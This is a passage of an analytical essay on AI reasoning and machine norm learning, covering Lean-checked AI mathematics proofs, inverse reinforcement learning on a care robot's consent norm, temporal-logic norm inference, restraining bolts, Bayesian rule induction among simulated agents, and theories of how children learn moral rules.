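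The exotic four-dimensional spheres, which OpenAI announced two days later, are harder to classify. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. This function and its inverse are both continuous, but the inverse has no finite slope at zero. One map that fails in this way doesn't show that a sphere is exotic, because another map might match the two spheres smoothly. Mathematicians rule out every smooth match at once with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly.

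OpenAI's model gave two proofs with different invariants. The lead paper uses one derived from Khovanov homology, a theory that came out of the study of knots, while the Lean proof uses one that counts solutions called monopoles. Lean has therefore verified that an exotic sphere exists, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but it has not checked the lead paper's argument. Morrison (2026), who helped to develop the approach used in the lead paper, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that "maybe it is nonsense" and invited others to have their AIs formalise it. People developed much of the theory, the model found how to use it, and Lean verified one of the two proofs.

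By contrast, the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis can hardly have been added afterwards. The hypothesis is a claim about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. Voss (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*, reports that Levent Alpöge released the proof in November as a Lean archive of 250,000 pages. More than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could read a proof that long from end to end. Lean probably guided the proof's construction as well as checking it, since one early mistake might have ruined thousands of later pages.

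In an earlier result on the same function, Claude raised the proportion of zeros known to lie where the hypothesis places them from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to combining several published results with a single inequality and to treating two kinds of zero together. Finding a new combination of known ideas like this is the sort of abstraction that Marcus had assigned to the symbolic side.

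### Part of the mind, instrument or safeguard?

In 1998 the philosophers David Chalmers, who moderated the 2017 debate, and Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it does the job that memory does in other people. We can apply a similar test to a language model's tools by asking what happens when we remove them.

AlphaGeometry's network only suggests what to draw, so it could not prove anything without the deduction engine. That makes the engine part of the reasoner. Lean is also part of the reasoner in AlphaProof, because its checks guide the search and help train the network. These systems support Marcus's claim that a capable system may need explicit symbols when it runs.

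Without Python, o3 still scored 88.9 per cent on AIME. Such a model uses Python as a tool, much as an accountant uses a calculator, and the usefulness of Python does not show that the model's own reasoning is symbolic. However, Marcus could fairly reply that writing a correct program requires some grasp of variables. The question would again be whether a network can learn operations over variables, and the study of Llama3-70B suggests that it can.

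Lean serves as a safeguard for the invariant subspace proof, which would be the same five pages without it, but with less reason to trust them. This is good evidence for hybrids as an engineering approach, since an unreliable reasoner becomes far more useful once a reliable checker can filter out its mistakes. It is little evidence about how the reasoner works, and none about which concepts it started with.

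Safeguards of this kind are also much easier to build for mathematics than for everyday life. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have agreed on exact definitions. The most ambitious attempt to formalize common sense is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 and which now contains more than 25 million axioms. One of them is "people love their children", which is not true of everyone. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Translating ordinary sentences into a formal language is another obstacle. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a much older model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. An inference engine would have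 accepted this statement and reasoned from it.

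## A care robot that must remember consent

If a robot could learn rules by watching people, nobody would have to translate the rules into a formal language first. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) compared two ways of doing this, inferring what people seem to want and inferring norms, which are shared standards for what one must, may or must not do. They cited Marcus's view that truly adaptive learning needs some top-down concepts, and proposed norms as a strong candidate for machine ethics, although norms are not on Marcus's list of ten.

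### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward and the system learns to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward it seems to maximise. A robot that sees people walk around a lawn even when they are in a hurry may infer that stepping on grass carries a penalty. It can then use that penalty to plan its own route through a different park.

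Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero for every action always fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. IRL therefore needs an inductive bias, like every other form of learning. The original algorithm, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin.

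IRL usually treats the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the reward depends only on that single step. A photograph of a ball in flight breaks this assumption, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Adding the ball's velocity to the state restores it. When the assumption holds, an agent gains nothing by remembering the past, since it can choose the best action from the current state alone.

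However, many norms depend on past events. For example, a shopper may walk out with a bag of food only after paying for it.

### The consent test

Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a robot that looks after a patient. At each step the robot either gives care or does not. The state consists of three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step (careGiven), whether the patient is consenting now (consentGiven), and whether the patient is withdrawing consent now (consentWithdrawn). At every step the patient signals consent with probability 0.1 and withdrawal with probability 0.1, never both, so 80 per cent of steps have no signal. The robot must give care exactly when the patient's last signal was consent.

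They wrote this norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "not" and "if … then":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true eventually, and p is true until then |

With → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the norm is

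G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In words, whenever the patient consents, the robot gives care until the patient withdraws consent, and whenever the patient withdraws consent, the robot gives no care until the patient consents again. The formula includes X because careGiven records an action one step after the robot takes it. Read literally, the formula also requires every patient who consents to withdraw consent eventually, since U requires its second part to come true. This requirement makes no difference in an endless simulation with random signals but would be odd for a real patient, and it is an easy mistake to make when writing norms by hand.

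In each of the experiment's 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL program inferred a reward from them, and a robot that maximised this reward then acted for another 30 runs of 30 steps, with only the random signals changed. In every trial, between 30 and 70 per cent of the robot's actions were wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues concluded that IRL could not represent the norm, because the right action depends on the last signal and the state no longer contains that signal once it has passed.

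### Was memory the problem?

This explanation leaves out careGiven, which records the robot's last action and can serve as its memory. With it, the state contains everything the robot needs to follow the rule "obey a signal if there is one, otherwise repeat your last action". Suppose the patient consents and the robot gives care. At the next step there is no signal, but careGiven is true, so the robot gives care again, and it continues until the patient withdraws consent. A mistake would persist until the next signal, but a robot that follows the rule makes no mistakes after the first signal.

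The form of the reward is a more likely cause of the failure. Kasenberg and colleagues gave the IRL program one feature for each of the six possible states, so the reward it inferred depended only on the state. But the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, since the action sets careGiven and the signals are random. The expected total of future rewards from giving care now is therefore the same in every state, and so is the total from not giving it. Whichever action is better in one state is better in all of them, so no reward of this form can make the robot prefer to give care after consent and not to give it after consent is withdrawn.

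A robot that always does the same thing would be wrong about half the time. Chance variation in the patient's signals would shift the results of individual trials by roughly 15 percentage points either way, which fits the reported range. If the robot instead received a reward of 1 for obeying a signal, or for repeating its last action when there is no signal, the correct rule would be optimal. This reward still satisfies the Markov assumption, and Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of a reward allows it to depend on the action. They did not test this version, so the diagnosis is not certain.

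Removing careGiven from the state would make the test require memory. A robot without memory could still obey the signals in 20 per cent of steps. In the other 80 per cent, the last signal is equally likely to have been consent or withdrawal, so the robot would be wrong half the time whatever it did, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of all steps.

| What the robot can see | How it chooses | Wrong actions in a long run |
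|---|---|---|
| Signal and last action | Reward on states alone | About 50% |
| Signal and last action | Reward on states and actions | 0% |
| Signal only | Any reward, no memory | 40% at best |
| Signal only | Memory of the last signal | 0% |

Kasenberg and colleagues are therefore right that standard IRL cannot learn some norms, although their experiment does not show this. They also anticipated the objection that designers could add the patient's current wishes to the state. A designer who knows which facts about the past will matter practically knows the norm already, which leaves little to learn. Adding the whole history does not work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice. The remaining option is a learner that works out for itself what to remember, and they point out that norm inference does this.

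But a neural network might do it too. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, and the consent norm needs only one such number:

m = 1 after consent, 0 after withdrawal, and otherwise unchanged

Training such a network to predict the demonstrator's actions could produce this memory without any temporal logic. Kasenberg and colleagues mention this possibility but object that such a network may be too hard to interpret for use in ethics. That is a good reason to want explicit norms in a hospital, where staff may need to inspect or correct them, but it doesn't show that a robot must start with the concept of a norm to learn one. Nobody tried a recurrent network in this experiment. DeepMind's AdA learned to use its memory to discover hidden rules, which suggests that remembering one bit would not be a serious obstacle.

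IRL has also changed since 2018. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine directly from an expert's behaviour. A reward machine uses a few internal states to track what has happened so far, so the same action can earn different rewards at different times. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a method that works without observing the rewards or the machine's states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also remove the need for labels marking the important events and show which data are sufficient, though they demonstrate this only in small grid worlds. In all these methods, designers still build in the general format of the memory, but the learner discovers what to store in it.

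### Searching for a short norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already developed the method of norm inference used in the comparison. It looks for a formula that is short and that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that changes state as events occur. For the consent norm, the automaton has to keep track of which signal came last.
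2. It combines the automaton's state with the state of the world. The combined state contains all the history the formula needs, so the Markov assumption holds again.
3. It calculates the violation cost of the demonstrations, which is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. Later steps count for less.
4. It subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour. The lower the result, the better the formula explains the demonstrations.

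If the formula is "the room is always clean" and the room is dirty one step and three steps after the start, the cost with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.63. If random behaviour would have a cost of 6, the score is 1.63 − 6 = −4.37. A formula that is always true has a cost of 0 in both cases and so scores 0, which means the program cannot get a good score by proposing a formula that nobody could violate.

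The search is evolutionary, like AlexNot's. It starts with 100 formulas, recombines and alters them over 50 generations, and keeps those that no other formula beats on both score and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted it to formulas that begin with G, so it could produce only standing rules. They also supplied the basic facts, such as whether the room is clean. The learner therefore started with a language for norms, a vocabulary and a preference for short rules, but no particular norm.

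They tested it in two small worlds, each time with three demonstrations of ten steps. In the first, an agent tried to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success. When the program used only what had happened, it found the correct norm, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs, and in the other 18 it returned a formula that is always false. When it used what the agent had tried to do, it found the correct norm in all 20. People also judge someone who tries and fails differently from someone who does not try.

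The second world contained a robot vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The norm behind its behaviour was, roughly, to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In every run, the program instead found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean again at some point", which are shorter and, according to Kasenberg and Scheutz, arguably describe the behaviour better. But a norm about how to act and a norm about what to achieve can require different behaviour in a new situation, for example if someone else offers to clean the room. The search took about nine hours with the better scoring method, in a world with only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz conceded that IRL could probably have solved both problems faster.

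The 2018 paper added a test in which the demonstrator had no norm. The demonstrator moved around a grid of 16 cells, each with a random reward, and Kasenberg and colleagues used norm inference to explain its movements. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred norms earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims, whether or not it has them. A good prediction therefore doesn't show that the demonstrator had a norm.

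Kasenberg and colleagues never ran norm inference on the consent task. They say only that it could find the norm in principle, but would take a long time in practice because the formula is so complex. The experiment therefore doesn't show that norm inference succeeds where the other method failed.

More recent methods search much faster. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner asks a teacher about cases on which the remaining formulas disagree. In one example, a delivery robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The learner's current formula allows the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", while a rival formula forbids it. The teacher rejects the sequence, so the learner switches to the rival. The learner needed 16 answers to find the correct norm, or 20 when the teacher gave no hint that something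 was missing.

Roy and Huang's learner found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. On average, it needed fewer than seven questions beyond its first ten examples. However, a computer program acted as the teacher, and the learner was given the target's approximate length. The longest targets had 7 parts by Roy and Huang's count, whereas the consent norm has about 14. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so this kind of search could still fail to find the consent norm.

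### Learning what shoppers must do

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) replaces the general search for formulas with a simpler rule. If demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions there, it treats those as permitted. It treats every action it has not observed as forbidden. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

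They tested the learner in a simulated supermarket with 27 kinds of food and norms that included bans on shoplifting, collisions and leaving a cart unattended. In the first task, the learner had to walk from a random place in the shop to the baskets. It received 1,000 demonstrations from an expert that had learned by trial and error, with penalties for breaking norms. The learner found an obligatory action for 278 (80 per cent) of the 349 squares where it had to decide what to do. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of its own training. An ordinary reinforcement learner without demonstrations took about 1,500 attempts to become good at it.

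Scheutz and Little also tried a version of IRL that uses maximum entropy to choose among the rewards that fit. It recovered a reward similar to the expert's but took about 50 hours. In the full shopping task, an ordinary reinforcement learner broke norms more than 50 times in some of its early attempts, while their learner could avoid violations by staying within what it had observed.

The comparison with the ordinary learner is uneven because only Scheutz and Little's learner had an expert to copy. A fairer comparison would be with behaviour cloning, which trains a system to imitate the demonstrator's action in each state without any concept of obligation. Scheutz and Little leave that to future work. Until someone runs it, their learner's speed is evidence that demonstrations help, but not that a built-in concept of a norm does.

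It is also doubtful that the system learned norms. The expert stepped north from a particular square because it was efficient, not because supermarkets require it, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparent obligation may just be the best action. Their learner starts with the concepts "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", but it cannot tell a rule from a habit.

A second procedure is meant to find more general obligations. It compares the places that different shopping trips have in common and records which facts change from one of these places to the next. From two trips, one to buy chicken and one to buy lettuce, it derived the rules that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave. These rules no longer refer to particular squares, so they might carry over to another shop. But the procedure doesn't distinguish a real norm, such as paying, from an ordinary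 part of shopping, such as putting something in the basket. It also gives no purpose for paying that could help the robot handle an exception.

The assumptions behind the method would cause trouble outside the simulation:

- Every action must have a predictable result. If someone bumped the robot into a square that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no permitted action there.
- Whatever the demonstrators happened not to do counts as forbidden, however harmless it is.
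- The demonstrators must never break a norm. One shopper who did would turn an obligation into a permission, whereas a learner that weighed the probabilities of rival rules could treat this as an exception.

Even a robot with explicit concepts of obligation and permission must remember the right facts to follow the consent norm. Suppose it sees only the current signal. When there is no signal, the demonstrators sometimes give care and sometimes do not, depending on what the patient said earlier. The robot would conclude that both are permitted, and might then give care to a patient who had refused it. Scheutz and Little suggest using reward machines for norms that depend on the past.

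### Norms that designers supply

If an authority already knows the norms, a robot doesn't have to infer them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to impose them on a reinforcement learner. The method is named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The authority writes the norms as formulas in temporal logic, and the learner gets an extra reward for satisfying them. An automaton for each formula tracks the relevant history.

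Rewarding compliance can backfire. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. The car also satisfies this rule when there are no pedestrians, so it could collect rewards by driving around empty streets and never finishing its journey. Later versions therefore punish violations instead. Half of the consent norm would become a description of what must not happen:

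F(consentWithdrawn ∧ (¬consentGiven U (care ∧ ¬consentGiven)))

This is true if the patient withdraws consent and the robot then gives care before the patient consents again. Here "care" refers to the robot's current action.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) added a ranking of the norms and a way to calculate the punishment needed to enforce each one. In the test, a merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. The only route to the market went through one such area. The merchant crossed it but avoided a second one, even though going through it would have let him collect more goods. The calculated punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. Each punishment has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by breaking the norm, so a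 lower-ranked norm can have a larger punishment. Designers can also suspend a norm or bring it back without retraining the agent, but calculating the punishments for just these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

A year later, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined restraining bolts with deep learning in Pac-Man. The neural network receives the state of each automaton along with the state of the game, so it doesn't have to learn what to remember. A norm against eating ghosts reduced the number eaten from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01. A norm with a deadline, to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, was harder. The better of two training methods reduced violations from 73 to 6 per cent of games. When the network had to learn from the screen image, it could follow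 each norm on its own, but training failed when the norms conflicted.

This is a hybrid system in Marcus's sense, and it works well when someone has written the norms and ranked them. But a strict ranking can go wrong. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out that if avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage. They therefore allow a large improvement on a less important norm to outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. Their system also relies on the game software to label events correctly, such as eating a ghost. A care robot would have to recognise consent from a nod or a tired "all right", and if it misread the person, it would apply the right norm to a situation it had misunderstood.

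## Inferring a group's rules from what its members do

Many of the norms a care robot will need are local and unwritten, so its designers cannot supply them all. New staff learn them largely by watching their colleagues. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes simulated agents that learn in a similar way. The agents start with the concept of a shared rule, and assume that the group may have rules that forbid or require something and that most members follow them. They then use Bayesian updating to work out which rules the group has.

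### A worked update

Suppose a newcomer has to find out whether a group forbids taking the last apple from a tree. It gives this rule a probability of 0.1. If the rule holds, members leave the last apple 95 per cent of the time. If there is no such rule, they leave it half the time. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the rule holds divided by the probability that it does not:

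new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the rule holds / its probability if there is no rule)

The odds start at 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Each time a member leaves the last apple, the odds grow by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five such observations, they are (0.1/0.9) × 1.9^5 ≈ 2.75, a probability of 0.73. If a member then takes the last apple, the factor is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.22.

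A sanction would reverse the effect of the violation. Suppose taking an apple leads to a scolding 80 per cent of the time if the rule holds and 2 per cent of the time if it does not. A scolding then multiplies the odds by 40, raising the probability that the rule holds from 0.22 to 0.92. If nobody scolds the person who took the apple, the probability falls to 0.05. A punished violation is therefore better evidence for this rule than two more members leaving the apple.

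The assumption that the rule is shared also matters. If five different members each leave the last apple once, the newcomer can count all five observations towards one rule. If it treated each member's behaviour as a personal habit, it would have only one observation per member, and the probability that any particular member avoids last apples would reach only 0.17. The newcomer would also have no reason to avoid last apples itself.

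Updating goes wrong when the true rule is not among the possibilities. Suppose the group forbids taking the last apple only in the evening, but the newcomer considers only a complete ban or no rule. It sees members take the last apple at ten of 20 chances in the morning and one of 20 in the evening. It will put the probability of a complete ban at about 1 in 7,400 and take the last apple in the evening. If it had watched only in the evening, it would have been more than 99.9 per cent sure of a complete ban. More data of the same kind would make it more confident in the same mistake, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the rules it is given. Designers can add more rules by generating them from smaller parts, as in the search for temporal logic formulas, but this slows the search.

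### Apples, a river and 68 possible rules

Oldenburg and Tan tested their agents in a world adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples are around them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Agents can clean the river or pay one another in apples. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

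The agents consider 68 possible rules, 31 of which are prohibitions and 37 obligations. One forbids taking apples from other agents' territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty. Each rule starts with a probability of 0.05. In the main experiment, the learner obeys a rule once its probability reaches 0.95.

To update these probabilities, the learner calculates what another agent would probably do if a given rule held. It assumes the chance of an action is proportional to exp(value of the action). In a simplified case, eating an apple is worth 1 and breaking the rule costs 1. Without the rule, an agent would leave the apple with a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the rule, eating the apple and leaving it are both worth 0, so the probability is 0.5. Each apple left uneaten multiplies the odds that the rule holds by about 1.86, and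 ten are enough to raise the rule's probability from 0.05 to above 0.95. The inference works because the learner already knows that agents like apples. It also starts with a fairly accurate model of how its world works.

In the main experiment, a learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents that followed five rules. Over 13 runs, it found 83 per cent of these rules on average. It also accepted roughly nine others, so only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the extra rules overlapped with the real ones, because the learner updated the probability of each rule separately, without accounting for evidence that another rule already explained. Others were coincidences. For example, the learner sometimes inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also missed the rule that farmers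 must pay their cleaner. Farmers had to catch up with the cleaner first, and they failed so often that the learner gave the rule a probability of only 0.4.

In another experiment, six agents had staggered ages, and a newcomer replaced each agent that died. Three of the original six knew the rules. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a general prohibition from everyone, but could learn a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. The agents also chose again every ten steps which of the rules they were unsure about to obey, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left less evidence for the next newcomer. The agents did not punish anyone, although *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures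 that newcomers adopt norms by observing sanctions.

Three agents that started without any established rules also came to agree on some. Each tried out rules it thought possible, and the others took its behaviour as evidence. Many of the resulting rules were useless, such as "Don't move if you are facing east", which apparently emerged in six of the 13 runs. This happens because each agent assumes that the others know the rules for certain. It mistakes their guesses for knowledge, and its own compliance then misleads them in turn. Agents that tracked how uncertain the others were might avoid this, but their calculations would be much harder.

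### Learners without the concept of a norm

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their agents' 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learners without explicit norms had needed in earlier studies, but they did not run such a learner in their own world. Their agents also had a planner and a model of the world from the start, so the difference does not show how much the concept of a norm contributed.

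Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, did test reinforcement learners without this concept. Their worlds are small grids laid out as places such as a café or a clothing shop, with 50 arbitrary norms about matters such as which door to leave by or how to queue. The newcomer has to complete a task without breaking the hidden norm. Two kinds of neural network, trained separately on each norm for a million steps, succeeded in 8 and 13 per cent of tests, and in only 2 per cent when the layout was new. At least one of them could move around well enough, since it completed the task every time when there were no penalties for violations or collisions.

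Language models did better after only 200 steps. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of tests and in 51.3 per cent with a new layout. But the models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they were instructed to keep a written hypothesis about the norm, so they started with the concept of a norm and many other advantages. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so the main difficulty was discovering the norm.

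The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped the belief only after the group penalised one of the model's own moves. With the figures in the apple example, two unpunished violations would reduce the probability of a rule from 0.95 to less than 0.01.

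*Reading the Room*, by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), comes closer to isolating the concept. A small language model answered exam questions and could see other models' reasoning only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. With only a memory of the last ten debates, it rarely followed the norm. It did much better when a separate module edited its messages to fit the group's norms. However, the simplest module only imitated the style of the other models' messages, without working out any rule, so the improvement doesn't show that a newcomer needs to represent norms.

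The modules also copied personal habits that nobody enforced. They did so even when a 200-word limit meant that copying left much less room for anything else, as when one habit was to begin with a sonnet. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied less when they had to give something up to do it. Enforcement separates a norm from a habit, so confusing the two is a serious error for a learner that is supposed to have the concept of a norm.

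### What people may start with

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people have an innate moral grammar, comparable to Chomsky's Universal Grammar. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, he objects to the idea that children only have to learn simple commands such as "share your toys". He compares even young children's moral competence to a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. Like Chomsky, he argues that children's experience is too limited to teach them all this.

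The philosopher Shaun Nichols offers a rival account in *Rational Rules*, in which people learn rules mostly through general statistical learning. Many rules are "act-based", which means they forbid causing something but not allowing it to happen. Adults seldom explain the difference, so a child may have to work out, for example, whether a rule forbids only putting toys on a shelf or also leaving them there when someone else has put them there.

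Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, think children can work it out from the examples by the "size principle". If two rules fit all the examples, the narrower one gains support, because the broader one would probably have produced other kinds of example too. Suppose that under the broader rule half of all violations would consist of leaving a toy on the shelf. If the child hears about n violations, and all of them consist of putting a toy there, the odds in favour of the narrower rule grow by

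1 / (1/2)^n = 2^n

Five examples favour it by 32 to 1.

One of their experiments shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), a single example of someone intentionally causing the forbidden outcome was enough for participants to infer that a rule was act-based. One example only doubles the odds, so participants probably favoured act-based rules already. A nativist can say that this preference is innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it because most of the rules they meet are act-based. Similarly, if every bag of marbles someone has opened held a single colour, they can predict from one red marble that the rest of a new bag is red. McCoy and Griffiths gave their network this sort of preference by training it on other languages.

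The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because adults have had years to learn such a preference, so studies of children are more informative. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide whom a norm applies to. They showed 480 adults, and a separate sample of children aged five to eight, violations of new rules in unfamiliar groups. Adults and older children used the evidence to judge whom a rule applied to. Younger children tended to apply the rule to outsiders whatever they had seen. This is evidence against the view that children automatically assume norms apply only within the group, but it doesn't show where the broader expectation comes from.

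Nichols's account also needs more built-in structure than the word "statistical" suggests. A learner can use the size principle to choose between a rule about causing and a rule about allowing only if it can already represent both. Concepts such as agent, intention and cause are close to what Spelke and Marcus regard as innate. Nichols can accept that these concepts are innate and still deny that moral principles are, which seems the simpler position on this evidence. Rex and Abrantes (2016) reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *Moral Nativism*. They find little evidence that moral judgement works like a grammar with innate principles and a few adjustable settings, but think that people learn norms so easily that the brain must be prepared for it in some way.

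### What a learner must represent

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but adding milk is not, because many people add it without demanding that others do. Malle and colleagues derive six requirements from human norms, and the agents in the apple world meet only some of them.

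| Requirement | Agents in the apple world |
|---|---|
| Distinguish what one must, may and must not do | They have obligations and prohibitions, and treat everything else as permitted |
| Tie each norm to a context | Rules have conditions, such as a dirty river and a cleaner's role |
| Estimate how many people follow the norm | They assume that nearly everyone does |
| Represent how strongly people demand it | Every prohibition has the same weight |
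| Resolve conflicts by the strength of the demand | They fulfil obligations in the order in which they arise |
| Organise related norms, for example in a network | They update each rule separately |

The second requirement is especially hard to meet. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday places, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms people named belonged to only one place. The fourth requirement is easy to confuse with probability. A learner may be certain that people mildly frown on something, or unsure whether they strictly forbid it. A single number cannot express both the strength of a norm and the learner's certainty about it, so Malle and colleagues suggest a scale from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (required), with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.

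They also explain why watching people is often not enough to learn their norms. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people give up something they want when they wait, and the agents in the apple world use the same clue. Prohibitions are harder to observe because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. Disapproval reveals a prohibition clearly, but it is rare where people behave well, and praise for ordinary compliance is rarer still. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot some norms at the start and letting it learn others from observation, feedback and instruction.

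### Learning norms by instruction

Tan had earlier worked with Brawer and Scassellati on a robot that learns from both instruction and examples, described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2019). They start from the observation that a short reprimand can convey several things at once. If the robot is about to throw something away and a person says "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot learns who owns the object, that it must not throw this object away, and that it must not throw away this person's things in general.

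The robot starts with the concepts of owning and forbidding, along with simple properties such as colour and location. It stores general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", separately from its estimates of who owns what. To learn a rule from examples, it looks for conditions that cover the forbidden cases and as few of the permitted ones as possible. If its rules forbid throwing away owned objects and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it can infer that the cup has an owner. But the cup might fall under a rule the robot hasn't learned. It looks for a new rule only when more than 10 per cent of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules.

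Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules. When it knew who owned each block, it predicted 99.5 per cent of permissions correctly after instruction about every block, and 78.7 per cent after instruction about a quarter of them. A system that assumes everything is allowed would have scored 58.3 per cent. When the system was told to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and was corrected as it worked, it made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for the one that assumes everything is allowed. The system learned quickly, but its designers had already supplied the concept on which two of the three rules depended.

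The demonstration on a real robot shows both the value and the limits of such a concept. The robot refused when a second person told it to throw away the first person's object. But it obeyed when the second person claimed to be the object's only owner, whereas a human would want some reason to believe the claim.

The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) learns from written sentences. It stores what people do separately from what they ought to do, so it can learn both "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal" without a contradiction. A learner that inferred norms only from how often people do things could not make this distinction.

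The system also represents conflicting testimony. Each statement assigns 0.9 of its weight to one answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted to allow for error. Suppose a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus and a friend says that you should not. "Optional" and "forbidden" each get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 stays uncommitted. The remaining 0.81 is contradictory, so the system discards it and divides the other weights by their total, 0.19. The result is 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 uncommitted. With no testimony, all the weight would be uncommitted, so the weights distinguish disagreement from ignorance. But the system gives the driver and the friend equal weight, although the driver presumably knows the rules of the bus better.

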